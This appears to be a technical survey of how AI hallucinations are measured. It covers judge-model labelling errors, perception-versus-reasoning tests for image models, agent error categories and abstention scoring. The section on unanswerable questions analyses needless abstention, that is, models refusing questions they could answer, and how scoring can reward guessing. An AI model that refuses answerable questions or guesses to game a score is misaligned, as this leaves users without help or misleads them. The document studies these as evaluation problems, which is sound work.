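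Judge models are much less reliable at explaining an error than at noticing one. In *AgentHallu*, the best of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the responsible step in 41.1% of the hallucinated runs, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. The five proprietary models averaged 54.9% on reasoning errors but only 11.6% on tool-use errors. GPT-5 improved from 32.7% to 42.7% when it read the record one step at a time, but used more than three times as much text.

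These figures may be too pessimistic for ordinary use. Liu, Yang and colleagues removed every run on which four judge models had fully agreed, so the easy cases were missing. The 13 models also all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Barke and colleagues measured how often a judge model chose the right category out of nine. GPT-5 was right in 31% to 59% of runs, depending on the type of task. They then gave it more evidence, such as a list of the rules the agent had broken or a checklist of questions about each category. With the best combination for each type of task, it was right in 46% to 66% of runs.

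Human annotators attributed 13 of 39 failed customer-service runs to requests that lacked necessary information, the largest category. With the checklist alone, GPT-5 never assigned that label correctly, and adding evidence of broken rules didn't help. It correctly labelled 75% of the runs in which the agent had departed from its instructions or plan, but Barke and colleagues explain that it used this category as a catch-all. A developer relying on GPT-5's labels would have tried to make the agent follow instructions more closely, when the most common problem was that the agent needed to ask the customer for more information.

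Other studies have found better results. According to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), the judge model for MAST, a widely used list of 14 failure types in multi-agent systems, matched experts with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. In *MASIF* (2026), two people checked 73 errors that Gemini 3.1 Pro had labelled, and both accepted 64 of them. They also found 21 errors that the model had missed, but both people independently found only five of these. If all 73 of its labels are treated as correct, the model found between 78% and 94% of the errors, depending on whether the other 16 count. An evaluator who checks only the labels a judge model has assigned will not find the errors it missed.

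Running a second judge model is an easy way to find doubtful labels, but it doesn't establish which labels are correct. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that judge models can assign different detailed causes to the same failure, even when they receive the same record and definitions.

### How labelling mistakes change a profile

Labelling mistakes can make a common type of error look rarer than it is, and a rare type look more common. Suppose a model makes 100 perception errors and 40 reasoning errors, and a labeller assigns each one to the correct category 80% of the time. The labeller will put 20 perception errors under reasoning and 8 reasoning errors under perception, so the totals become 88 and 52.

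| | True number | Number after labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Perception errors | 100 | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88 |
| Reasoning errors | 40 | 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40 = 52 |

The total is still 140, but the difference between the categories has shrunk from 60 to 36. If sorting accuracy is a in both categories, the difference is multiplied by 2a − 1, which is 0.6 here. At 50% accuracy, both categories would have 70 errors, whatever the model's real weaknesses were.

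The same labelling mistakes can make an improvement look smaller than it is. If a developer eliminated all 40 reasoning errors, the labeller would still report 20, because it would put a fifth of the 100 perception errors in that category. The reported number would fall from 52 to 20, a drop of 62% instead of 100%.

A labeller that is less accurate on one category than another can exaggerate the difference between them. For example, a model might make 100 perception errors and 40 reasoning errors, a difference of 60. If the labeller recognises 95% of the perception errors but only 60% of the reasoning errors, and assigns the rest to the other category, it reports 111 perception errors and 29 reasoning errors, a difference of 82. A judge model that uses one category as a catch-all is likely to produce this pattern.

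An evaluator can correct for these mistakes after measuring them. People label a random sample of errors from each category without seeing the judge model's labels, and the evaluator counts how often each true category receives each label. With two categories and equal accuracy, the correction is:

true perception errors = (reported perception errors − (1 − a) × all errors) / (2a − 1)

For the example, this gives (88 − 0.2 × 140) / 0.6 = 100. The correction can still help when the accuracy estimate is slightly off. If the estimate had been 75% or 85% instead of 80%, the corrected number would have been 106 or 96, still closer to the truth than 88. But as the accuracy approaches 50%, the divisor approaches zero, and small errors in the estimate produce large errors in the result. At that point, clearer category definitions or a better labeller will help more than a correction.

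## Separating misseeing from misreasoning in models that take images

A wrong answer about an image is harder to classify than one about a text. The model may have misread the image, ignored it and answered from what is usually true, or read it correctly and drawn the wrong conclusion. HalluWorld's perception probes avoid part of this problem by giving the model every scene as text.

Suppose a user photographs a sign on a shop door that reads "Monday closed, Tuesday to Saturday 9–5, Sunday 10–4" and asks whether the shop is open at 3 p.m. on Sunday. The model says no. It may have matched "closed" with the wrong day. It may have relied on the fact that many shops close on Sundays instead of using the sign. Or it may have read "10–4" correctly and wrongly concluded that 3 p.m. is too late. A sharper photograph might prevent the first error, but it wouldn't correct the reasoning in the third.

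An evaluator can narrow down the explanation by changing the question, replacing the image or editing it.

### Asking about the visible facts first

The simplest procedure splits the question into what the sign says and what follows from it:

1. Show the photograph and ask the original question.
2. In a new conversation, show it again and ask, "What hours does the sign give for Sunday?"
3. In that second conversation, ask the original question.

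If the original answer was wrong, the other two answers suggest why.

| Sunday hours | Answer that follows | Likely reason for the original error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right or wrong | The model misread the sign or reported what is usual |
| Right | Wrong | The model drew the wrong conclusion |
| Right | Right | The model can read the sign and reason from it, but failed to do both unprompted |

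The last row is the least certain. The question about Sunday's hours directs the model to the relevant line, so a correct reply doesn't prove that it read that line the first time. The model's answers may also vary by chance, which the evaluator can check by repeating the original question several times.

*Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (Lu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example with an image of a tiny red ball and a big red cube. The question asks for the shape of the big thing that is the same colour as the tiny ball. The model answered "sphere", and its written reasoning described a large red sphere. It may have misperceived the cube, or it may have confused the ball's shape with that of the big object. Asking it to list the big objects with their colours and shapes would help to distinguish these two errors.

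The evaluator should also ask the fact questions when the original answer was right. In another case, an image gives the square root of 2 as 1.41421, and the question is whether the value lies between 1.40 and 1.41. The correct answer is no. The model misread the value as 1.44 and then replied that it was not between 1.0 and 1.1. A test that marked only the yes-or-no answer would count this as correct, although the model misreported both the number and the range.

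### Replacing the image with a description

The next procedure removes the need to read the image at all:

1. Write down the facts in the image that bear on the question, without stating the conclusion. For the shop, copy out the opening hours.
2. Have a second person check the description against the image and confirm that it contains enough to answer the question.
3. Give the model the description instead of the image and ask the original question.

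If the model now answers correctly, it probably failed to get the facts from the photograph. If it is still wrong, it is reasoning incorrectly even with the correct facts, though it may have misread the photograph as well.

But a description can also make the reasoning easier, because it picks out the relevant facts and puts them in order. The photograph may also include a phone number, a holiday notice and a reflection of the street. The evaluator can test for this by writing a fuller description that includes the irrelevant details. If the model answers correctly from the short description but not from the full one, at least part of its difficulty is in finding or using the relevant facts, not in vision. The procedure doesn't work for every image, because some descriptions give away the answer. For example, it is hard to describe two lines precisely without revealing which one is longer.

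Using both procedures gives more information than using either alone. In an invented test with photographs of 200 signs, a model gives 50 wrong answers. For each wrong answer, the evaluator then asks a separate fact question about the sign and tries the description.

| | Right answer from the description | Wrong answer from the description |
|---|---|---|
| Fact question answered wrongly | 18 | 6 |
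| Fact question answered correctly | 10 | 16 |

The 18 errors in the top left are probably misreadings, and the 16 in the bottom right are probably faulty conclusions. In 6 cases, the model had trouble with both reading and reasoning. In the remaining 10, it could read the sign when asked and could reason from the text, but it failed when it had to do both. It may have ignored the sign, or the extra questions may have been easier. A report with only two categories would have to put these last two groups, 16 of the 50 errors, in categories that don't clearly fit.

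The evaluator has to ask the fact question about all 200 signs to turn these counts into a perception rate. If the model misread another 9 signs but still answered the original question correctly, its perception rate would be 33 out of 200, or 16.5%.

### Changing the image so that the usual answer is wrong

Neither procedure shows clearly whether the model relied on the image or on what is usual. For that, the evaluator needs a pair of images:

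1. Choose a question with a usual answer, such as whether a shop is open on Sunday.
2. Prepare one image in which the usual answer is true and another in which it is false, changing as little else as possible. Here, one sign says "Sunday closed" and the other says "Sunday 10–4".
3. Ask the same question about both images and compare the answers.

A model that uses the sign correctly will change its answer, so one that answers "no" both times has either ignored the sign or failed to see the difference. The evaluator should count a pair as correct only if both answers are right, because a model that always gives the usual answer would otherwise score 50%.

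In an example from Lu and colleagues, an election map is altered to show Texas in blue, the colour for the Democrats, and a model is asked whether the Republicans won Texas in 2020 according to the map. The model stated that Texas was red and answered yes. Lu and colleagues call this a perceptual error, and the model did misreport the colour. But the Republicans did win Texas in 2020, so the model might have inferred the colour from the result it expected. An evaluator could test this by putting the same colours on a map of an invented country, where the model has no result to recall. If the model read those colours correctly, its expectation about Texas would be the more likely cause of the error.

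In a second case, the image contains Ronald Reagan's well-known appeal to Mikhail Gorbachev to tear down the Berlin Wall, but the text names Leonid Brezhnev, an earlier Soviet leader, instead of Gorbachev. The model mentioned Brezhnev repeatedly in its written reasoning, then concluded that the text was addressed to Gorbachev. It had evidently read the name, so Lu and colleagues classify the error as faulty reasoning. The wrong answers about the map and the speech both follow the familiar facts, so only the intermediate statements distinguish the two errors. Those statements are useful clues, but a model's written reasoning may not fully explain how it reached its answer.

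The question has to include the words "according to the map", because otherwise "yes" is true whatever the map shows.

### From object lists to paired images

Early tests of image-reading models mostly checked whether the models could tell which objects were present. CHAIR, from 2018, compares the objects mentioned in a caption with those in the image. Its score can be the share of mentioned objects that are absent or the share of captions that mention at least one absent object. POPE, from 2023, uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Its hardest version includes questions about absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture, so a guess based on what usually appears together is more likely to be wrong. AMBER, also from 2023, tests both free descriptions and yes-or-no answers, and covers objects' attributes and relations as well as their presence.

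Such questions require little inference, so a wrong answer usually comes from misreading the image or answering from expectation. HallusionBench, published in 2024, uses charts, maps and optical illusions as well as ordinary pictures. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for image-reading models, describes it as a set of about 1,129 yes-or-no questions on 346 images, some edited. The benchmark pairs true and falsified versions to check whether a model's answers are consistent. It also separates questions that depend on the image from those a model could answer from general knowledge, which the image may contradict.

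Newer tests have partly replaced these. *VFaith* (2025), which tests whether models reason from the image or from memory, calls POPE's simple yes-or-no tasks insufficient for more advanced models. But CHAIR was still in use in 2026, and newer benchmarks take some of their questions from HallusionBench.

A better score on an object test may not carry over to harder questions. CLIP-guided decoding uses a separate model to favour sentences that match the image. According to Lu and colleagues, it reduced the share of captions with an invented object (the CHAIR score) from 44.7% to 29.7% for LLaVA-1.5, an older model. When they applied it to three newer models that write out their reasoning, accuracy fell on all five benchmarks for every model. Kimi-VL, for example, dropped from 64.8% to 52.1% on HallusionBench. The comparison is indirect because the models differ, and Lu and colleagues were promoting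 a rival method. Still, a developer who saw only the CHAIR result could easily have expected an improvement on these benchmarks.

### Longer reasoning and attention to the image

Writing out more reasoning may help a model draw conclusions but make it worse at reporting what is in the picture. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. The reasoning models hallucinated more on five sets of perception questions.

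RH-Bench has 500 questions to measure perception and 500 to measure reasoning. The perception questions come from four existing sets, including HallusionBench, and the reasoning questions from four others, including the mathematics sets MathVista and MathVision. Both halves contain multiple-choice and open-ended questions. GPT-4o marks the open-ended answers, and an answer to a perception question counts as a hallucination if it scores below 3 on a scale from 0 to 6.

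The table gives the results for the six larger models, each with about seven billion parameters. The error rates were calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Perception errors | Reasoning errors | RH-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-OneVision | 44.3% | 55.8% | 0.46 |
| ThinkLite-VL | 36.7% | 49.6% | 0.52 |
| OpenVLThinker | 40.8% | 51.1% | 0.54 |
| MM-Eureka | 38.0% | 46.0% | 0.55 |
| MM-R1 | 39.7% | 46.0% | 0.57 |
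| Ocean-R1 | 37.7% | 48.2% | 0.63 |

The three smaller models, with about three billion parameters, made more perception errors (47.2% to 51.3%) than any of the other six. All nine are small open models from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

RH-AUC measures how well a model balances perception and reasoning as its reasoning gets longer or shorter. Liu, Xu and colleagues plot the model's perception and reasoning accuracy at several lengths and calculate the area under the curve. A model that makes fewer errors can still have a lower RH-AUC. MM-Eureka's reasoning error rate is 2.2 points lower than Ocean-R1's, and their perception error rates are almost the same, but Ocean-R1 has the higher RH-AUC. A developer who plans to vary the length of reasoning might therefore prefer Ocean-R1, while one who will use the models at their normal length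 has a reason to choose MM-Eureka.

RH-Bench scores perception and reasoning separately, but its reasoning questions also include images, so perception errors can lower the reasoning score. If a model misreads a diagram and then calculates correctly from the wrong numbers, the mistake counts as a reasoning error. Some HallusionBench questions require knowledge or inference as well as sight. Replacing the images with written descriptions in a sample of RH-Bench's reasoning questions would show how many errors began with a misreading.

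#### What happens as the reasoning grows

Liu, Xu and colleagues also examined the models' attention to each part of the input. The reasoning model they analysed gave less weight to the image and more to the user's instructions than its non-reasoning counterpart did. When they lengthened the reasoning, the weight on the image fell further. In one example, the model correctly reported a grey wall after normal-length reasoning but got it wrong after longer reasoning.

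They controlled the length in several ways, such as limiting the number of words or adding "Wait" to make the model continue. Their main method changed the model's internal state directly. They averaged its state over long pieces of reasoning and over short ones, then added a small multiple of the difference:

new state = current state + α × (average for long reasoning − average for short reasoning)

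A positive α makes the reasoning longer, and a negative α makes it shorter. As the reasoning got longer, accuracy generally rose and then fell, and it tended to peak at shorter lengths on perception questions than on mathematics questions. But removing the content of the reasoning made the models worse at both kinds of question, so less reasoning did not always improve perception.

Lower attention to the image may not be the main cause of the errors. Long and short reasoning can differ in more than length, so adding the difference between them may also change those other features. Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, point out that image-reading models lose attention to the image even without extended reasoning. They looked for a cause specific to reasoning models and found that invented content appears mainly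 in associative steps, where the model moves from one idea to a related one. The two explanations are compatible, since a model could take more of these steps when it gives the image less weight.

*Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) also found reduced attention to the image in reasoning models. It used CHAIR to score the written reasoning and the final answer separately. The answer almost never contained a hallucination when the reasoning had none, so the reasoning is a good place to look for the original error. However, easier images may also improve both the reasoning and the answer.

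*MM-THEBench* (2026) tests the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Each question comes with a list of steps that a sound answer must include, and the benchmark classifies hallucinations in the model's reasoning as errors of knowledge, perception or reasoning. This resembles asking the model about the visible facts first, except that the evaluator checks the steps the model has already written instead of asking separate questions. The boundary between perception and reasoning is still not always clear, because the benchmark has a "spatial" subtype under both. Recognizing that a cup is left of a plate seems to belong under perception, while working out what someone across the table would see also requires inference.

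### Errors of agents that operate a screen

An agent that uses an app has to read a screenshot, decide what to do and then click or type in the right place. *HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors of such agents into eight subtypes.

| Group | Subtype | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | State of the screen | Typing into a field before selecting it |
| Perception | Existence of an element | Clicking a back arrow that isn't there |
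| Perception | Attribute of an element | Tapping a slider that the agent should drag |
| Perception | Relation between elements | Clicking empty space instead of the intended button |
| Reasoning | Instruction | Opening the settings when told to click the first slide |
| Reasoning | Context | Taking an action that doesn't match the agent's own reasoning |
| Reasoning | Logic | Deciding to go back to find meeting details, for no valid reason |
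| Reasoning | Fact | Confusing Parinacota, a hamlet in Chile, with Paris |

Jin and colleagues count an action as hallucinated if the agent prefers it to the best available action and it is worse than that action by more than a set margin. The best available action is the best one that someone could choose seeing only what the agent sees, so the agent isn't blamed for missing information that the screen hides. In practice, human experts judge what that action would have been. The definition also covers ignored instructions, so it is broader than the reference-world definition.

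#### One error with two possible explanations

Some errors fit several subtypes, and Jin and colleagues allow up to three labels per case. They also record how the labels are related, which the multiple-label rules for agent runs do not. They use "and" when the agent made separate errors in different places, and "or" when it made one error with more than one possible explanation.

The "or" label is useful when an evaluator can't tell from the evidence whether a model missaw the image or made a later mistake. In one case, an agent wrote that it would click the "Layers" button on a map but clicked elsewhere on the map. It may have misunderstood what the button looked like, misjudged where it was, or failed to turn a correct decision into the right click. In a similar case, the agent also described the button's shape correctly, so Jin and colleagues ruled out the first explanation. They kept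 the other two, one of which counts as perception and the other as reasoning. An evaluator could then draw numbered boxes on the screenshot and ask the agent which box contains the button. If the agent chose the correct number, it could probably see where the button was, and the mistake more likely happened when it produced the click.

Much of this detail is lost when a model does the labelling. The judge model gives each case one label, for the first error it finds, and is told to check perception before reasoning. If an agent makes both kinds of error, the judge will probably report only the perception error, which can overstate perception's share of the errors. On the cases that people labelled, Jin and colleagues count the judge as correct if it gives any of the accepted labels, so its accuracy score doesn't show whether it recognised the ambiguity.

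#### Results from different judges

Jin and colleagues tested three agents on tasks chosen because agents often fail them. The table shows overall hallucination rates according to three judge models. The figures in brackets are the share of human-labelled cases that each judge sorted correctly.

| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash (81.4%) | Seed 1.8 (68.8%) | Qwen3-VL (60.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.5% | 56.6% | 56.7% |
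| GUI-Owl-7B | 54.5% | 39.0% | 41.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.3% | 38.5% | 40.2% |

GUI-Owl's hallucination rate is 13 points higher than UI-TARS's with Gemini as the judge, but only half a point higher with Seed. Gemini was the most accurate judge on the labelled cases, so its figures deserve more weight. However, the choice of judge affects GUI-Owl's result far more than the other agents' results, and we can't tell why from the labelled cases.

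Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model, made more perception errors than UI-TARS, which is specialised for operating screens. Many of these errors were about the relations between elements. UI-TARS made more reasoning errors, especially by ignoring instructions. Jin and colleagues conclude that their categories separate misperception from faulty reasoning. The contrast between the models is plausible, but it depends on judges whose accuracy varied with who had labelled the cases. Seed, one of the judges, matched 73.6% of one annotator's labels and 52.5% of another's. The annotators worked on different cases, so some sets may have been harder, although Gemini did about equally well on both annotators' cases.

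Jin and colleagues then trained the agents to describe the screen before interpreting it and choosing an action. Compared with similar training without this structure, the hallucination rate, as measured by Gemini, fell from 39.2% to 29.3% for Qwen2.5-VL, from 34.0% to 26.9% for GUI-Owl and from 35.8% to 29.1% for UI-TARS. Describing the screen first may therefore reduce hallucinations as well as test for them. But the training also made the agents check their action against their reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the description.

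### What the 200 inspected cases leave unexplained

Lu and colleagues inspected 200 hallucinations by hand and attributed roughly 16% to perceptual bias, 20% to reasoning drift and 10% to both together. They don't say how they chose the cases, who labelled them or what caused the rest.

Most of the hallucinations have neither label, but the exact share depends on whether the 10% is already counted in both other figures. If it isn't, the three groups cover 46% of the cases and leave 54%, or about 108 hallucinations. If it is, they cover only 26% and leave 74%, or about 148. The gap between perception and reasoning is about 8 cases, too small in a sample of 200 to show that reasoning errors are more common.

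Other studies suggest that in some of the remaining cases, the model may have lacked a fact, ignored an instruction or given the usual answer without using the image. Some cases may also have been too ambiguous to label, or the definitions may have been too narrow. Lu and colleagues define perceptual bias as a failure of the model's early layers to focus on the relevant parts of the image, and reasoning drift as a loss of earlier steps in its later layers. A person reading an answer can't observe either directly. If the labellers also required a particular attention pattern, they may have left out ordinary misreadings and faulty conclusions that didn't show it.

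Lu and colleagues' own experiment gives another reason to treat the two labels with caution. They identified attention heads, the small components that direct a model's attention, that seemed to serve perception or reasoning, then strengthened one group at a time. The table shows Ocean-R1's accuracy after each change.

| Heads strengthened | HallusionBench | MathVision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 20.1% |
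| Perception only | 48.2% | 26.0% |
| Reasoning only | 54.4% | 24.4% |

Ocean-R1 did better on HallusionBench with its reasoning heads strengthened and better on mathematics with its perception heads strengthened, the reverse of what one might expect. Kimi-VL followed the expected pattern, scoring 62.8% on mathematics with the reasoning heads strengthened and 58.5% with the perception heads strengthened, but the difference on HallusionBench was only half a point. The heads may do something other than their labels suggest, or both benchmarks may require a mixture of sight and inference. An evaluator who repeats the inspection could apply the three image procedures to each case and report how many still fit neither category.

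## Scoring questions that cannot be answered

A question about the current input, an earlier fact or the effect of an action has a correct answer, so an evaluator can mark each response right or wrong. Some of the questions that test uncertainty can't be settled from the evidence. The best response to these is an *abstention*, in which the model declines to answer or says that the answer can't be determined. But a model can also abstain when the evidence does settle the question, so the evaluator has to record both whether the question can be answered and how the model responded.

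| | Correct definite answer | Wrong definite answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | Right | Error | Needless abstention |
| Unanswerable question | Not possible | Uncertainty failure | Right |

It is fair to call a refusal needless when the input contains the answer, but less fair when the model has to rely on stored knowledge. A model that never learned a date is right to decline to give it, even though the date exists.

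*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts any response that avoids a direct answer as an abstention, whether it says "I don't know", asks for missing information or points out a false assumption in the question. For example, if a user's dog has a prescription for 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and the user asks how much to give her, a good response asks for the dog's weight. The benchmark's unanswerable questions also include ones that have no agreed answer, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training.

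### Three rates from the same responses

Suppose a model gives c correct answers and w wrong answers to a set of answerable questions, and abstains on the other a. An evaluator can calculate at least three error rates from these numbers:

error rate over all questions = w / (c + w + a)

error rate over attempted questions = w / (c + w)

wrong share of non-correct responses = w / (w + a)

In a hypothetical example, two models receive the same 100 questions. Model A answers 60 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and abstains on 20. Model B answers 30 correctly and 15 incorrectly, and abstains on 55.

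| | Model A | Model B | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate over all questions | 20% | 15% | B |
| Error rate over attempted questions | 25% | 33% | A |
| Wrong share of non-correct responses | 50% | 21% | B |

Model B gives fewer wrong answers because it answers fewer questions. But when it answers, it is wrong a third of the time, so users have less reason to trust an answer from B than one from A. The last row shows how often each model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a correct one.

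Researchers have published all three under the name "hallucination rate" or a similar name. OpenAI uses the error rate over all questions for its SimpleQA results, discussed below. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark on stored knowledge, excludes abstentions from the denominator of one of its two rates, and the figures from Bang and colleagues for Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o also covered only attempted questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, divides the number of wrong answers by the number of all responses that were not correct. Readers comparing rates from different sources therefore have to check the denominators first.

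### Matched questions and needless abstention

A model that replies "can't be determined" to every question is useless, but its failure rate is 0% if the uncertainty category contains only unanswerable questions. The evaluator can detect this by adding answerable questions that look as similar as possible to the unanswerable ones and reporting how often the model abstains on them.

Kirichenko and colleagues built such pairs from mathematics and science problems by matching each original with a copy that left out the information before the final question. For example, a problem might say that a crate holds 12 jars and a shop orders five crates, then ask how many jars the shop receives. The copy would contain only the question. This method is quick, but the copies are shorter than the originals, so a model could do well by abstaining on short questions. Replacing the missing fact with an irrelevant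 one of the same length, as in the greenhouse example, avoids this.

The table shows invented results for 100 pairs.

| | Definite answers to unanswerable questions | Abstentions on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 100% right to abstain, so 0% | 100% |
| Never abstains | 100% | 0% |
| Model C | 10% | 30% |
| Model D | 20% | 5% |

Model C has the lower uncertainty failure rate, but it withholds 30 answers that it could have given, while model D withholds only five. Counting both needless abstentions and definite answers to unanswerable questions, C makes 40 mistakes and D makes 25. C is still the better choice if a definite answer to an unanswerable question does more than two and a half times as much harm as a needless abstention.

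Kirichenko and colleagues report *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and *precision*, the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. Model C has 90% recall and 75% precision, while model D has 80% recall and 94% precision. A disadvantage of precision for a category breakdown is that it depends on the proportion of questions that are unanswerable. If the test had nine answerable questions for every unanswerable one, D's precision would fall from 94% to 64%, even though it would still abstain on 5% of the answerable questions. This rate of needless abstention is easier to compare across tests.

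The tested models, all from 2025 or earlier, generally had high precision, meaning they rarely abstained without reason, but they often failed to abstain when they should have. Two models with extra training in reasoning had on average 24% lower recall than the versions without it. A small language model judged which responses were abstentions. It was right about 88% of the time on a sample that people checked, so small differences between models may come from its errors.

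On questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained, the more accurate models tended to abstain in fewer of the cases where they should have. Accuracy therefore can't substitute for an abstention score.

### The confidence at which answering pays

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which summarizes a research paper of the same title, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows were calculated from the published figures.

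| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Error rate over attempted questions | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong share of non-correct responses | 33% | 99% |

The o4-mini model is slightly more accurate than the GPT-5 model, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. The GPT-5 model's abstention rate is 51 points higher, its wrong-answer rate is 49 points lower, and its correct-answer rate is only 2 points lower. It has the lower error rate whichever denominator the evaluator uses. As with Llama and GPT-4o, these are different models, so the gap isn't due to abstention alone.

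*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why scoring by accuracy encourages guessing. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing, so a model can never lose points by guessing. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know".

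A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs k points and an abstention earns 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if

p > k / (1 + k)

With a penalty of 1 point, answering pays when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3 points the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 points it is 90%. An evaluator who wants a particular threshold t can set the penalty to t / (1 − t). (Kalai and colleagues give the same formula but list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%. A penalty of 2 actually gives a threshold of about 67%.)

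On the SimpleQA figures, with a penalty of k points per wrong answer, the GPT-5 model scores 22 − 26k and o4-mini scores 24 − 75k, so any penalty above about 0.04 points puts the GPT-5 model ahead. With a penalty of 1 point, the scores are −4 and −51. But a model that always abstains scores 0 and beats both, so correct answers still need to be reported as well. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, published when the test launched, describes the ideal model as one that gives as many correct answers as possible and as few incorrect ones.

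Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the threshold and penalty in the instructions for each question. Otherwise, one model may answer when it is 60% sure and another only when it is 90% sure, and the choice of penalty decides which scores higher. Stating the threshold also lets the evaluator ask the same questions with thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% and measure the error rate over attempted questions each time. A model that judges its own confidence well and follows the 90% instruction should get fewer than 10% of its attempted questions wrong.

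The right penalty depends on how much harm an error does, so a wrong drug dose needs a different threshold from a wrong opening time. Kalai and colleagues think this makes it impractical to base a general benchmark on real harms, but an organisation that tests its own tool may know roughly what those harms are.

Some answers also don't fit the categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know", as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. If someone was born on 30 September and a model says "sometime in autumn", the answer is true but less precise than the question requires. An evaluator can add a grade for partial answers but then has to decide how each formula should count them.

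### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from Artificial Analysis that penalises errors in this way. At launch it had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer from stored knowledge, without searching the web, and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. A language model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the correct energy content of a fuel is 24.8, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

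With p now standing for the number of partially correct answers, and i for incorrect ones, the two main measures are

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score when confidence is above 50%. Scores range from −100 to 100, and a model that always abstains scores 0. Jackson and colleagues admit that such a model would have ranked fourth among the 36 they tested, although no model attempted fewer than 42% of the questions.

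Two real models in the launch results show the same contrast as models A and B. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% and the highest index, 4.8. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of only 16%, but its hallucination rate was 26%, about half the roughly 49% implied by Opus's figures. Among attempted questions, excluding partial answers, Haiku had the higher error rate, about 58% compared with about 46% for Opus (calculated from the published figures). Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Haiku may suit systems with search, because an abstention can then trigger a search.

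#### Results in October 2026

The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, calls the index the "net score". It drops questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than on the original version even though they haven't become worse. A different model leads on each of its three measures. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

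Readers can work out some of the missing figures from the formulas. Claude Fable 5.1's net score is 46, so about 22% of its responses were wrong and its hallucination rate was about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, which implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. Gemini 4 Argon isn't among the top three by net score, so it answered at most about 49% correctly. Its very low hallucination rate therefore comes with many unanswered or partly answered questions.

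A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. A model that small is unlikely to have known most of the answers, so it probably abstained on nearly every question.

The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves, because the denominator leaves out correct answers. Of every 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 68 correctly and 22 incorrectly, and it abstained or gave partial answers on the other 10. If it had answered five of those 10 correctly and made no new errors, its hallucination rate would have risen from 69% (22 of 32) to 81% (22 of 27).

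This affects the company's overall ranking of models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of its Intelligence Index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate counts for another 5%. In the example, the five extra correct answers would add 0.5 points for accuracy but subtract about 0.6 for hallucination, so the model's index would fall slightly. A model that always abstained would receive the full 5 points for hallucination. The error rate over all questions avoids the denominator problem, and it leaves out little if the evaluator publishes accuracy beside it.

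AA-Omniscience tests only part of the uncertainty category. All of its questions have a correct answer, so a model that abstains either doesn't know the answer or isn't sure of it. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model would notice that a log or document lacks the information needed to answer a question.

### What HalluWorld's uncertainty probes measure

HalluWorld is meant to test whether a model abstains when a question cannot be answered. GPT-5.5 with thinking fails 0.1% of the uncertainty probes in the gridworlds but 23.1% (24 of 104) in the command-line test. Liu and colleagues suggest that abstaining becomes much harder in realistic settings. This explanation requires "can't determine" to be the correct answer in both tests, and the paper's two command-line examples give reason to doubt that it is.

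In one example, an agent is trying to compile a program. The question asks whether two file records came from the same folder the compile commands used. The terminal shows the agent working in a subfolder, but the records come from the folder above, where the files were not found. The correct answer is "contradicted", because the evidence shows that the folders were different.

The other example is the LoRA session, in which the agent's script finished without an error. The question is whether the saved add-on contains anything learned from the training data. The script loads the data but only counts the examples and has no training loop, so the correct answer is again "contradicted". This is a good test of whether a model mistakes a finished script for a trained model, but the question can be answered from the evidence. A model that replied "can't determine" would be wrong, and the benchmark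 would count its abstention as a hallucination.

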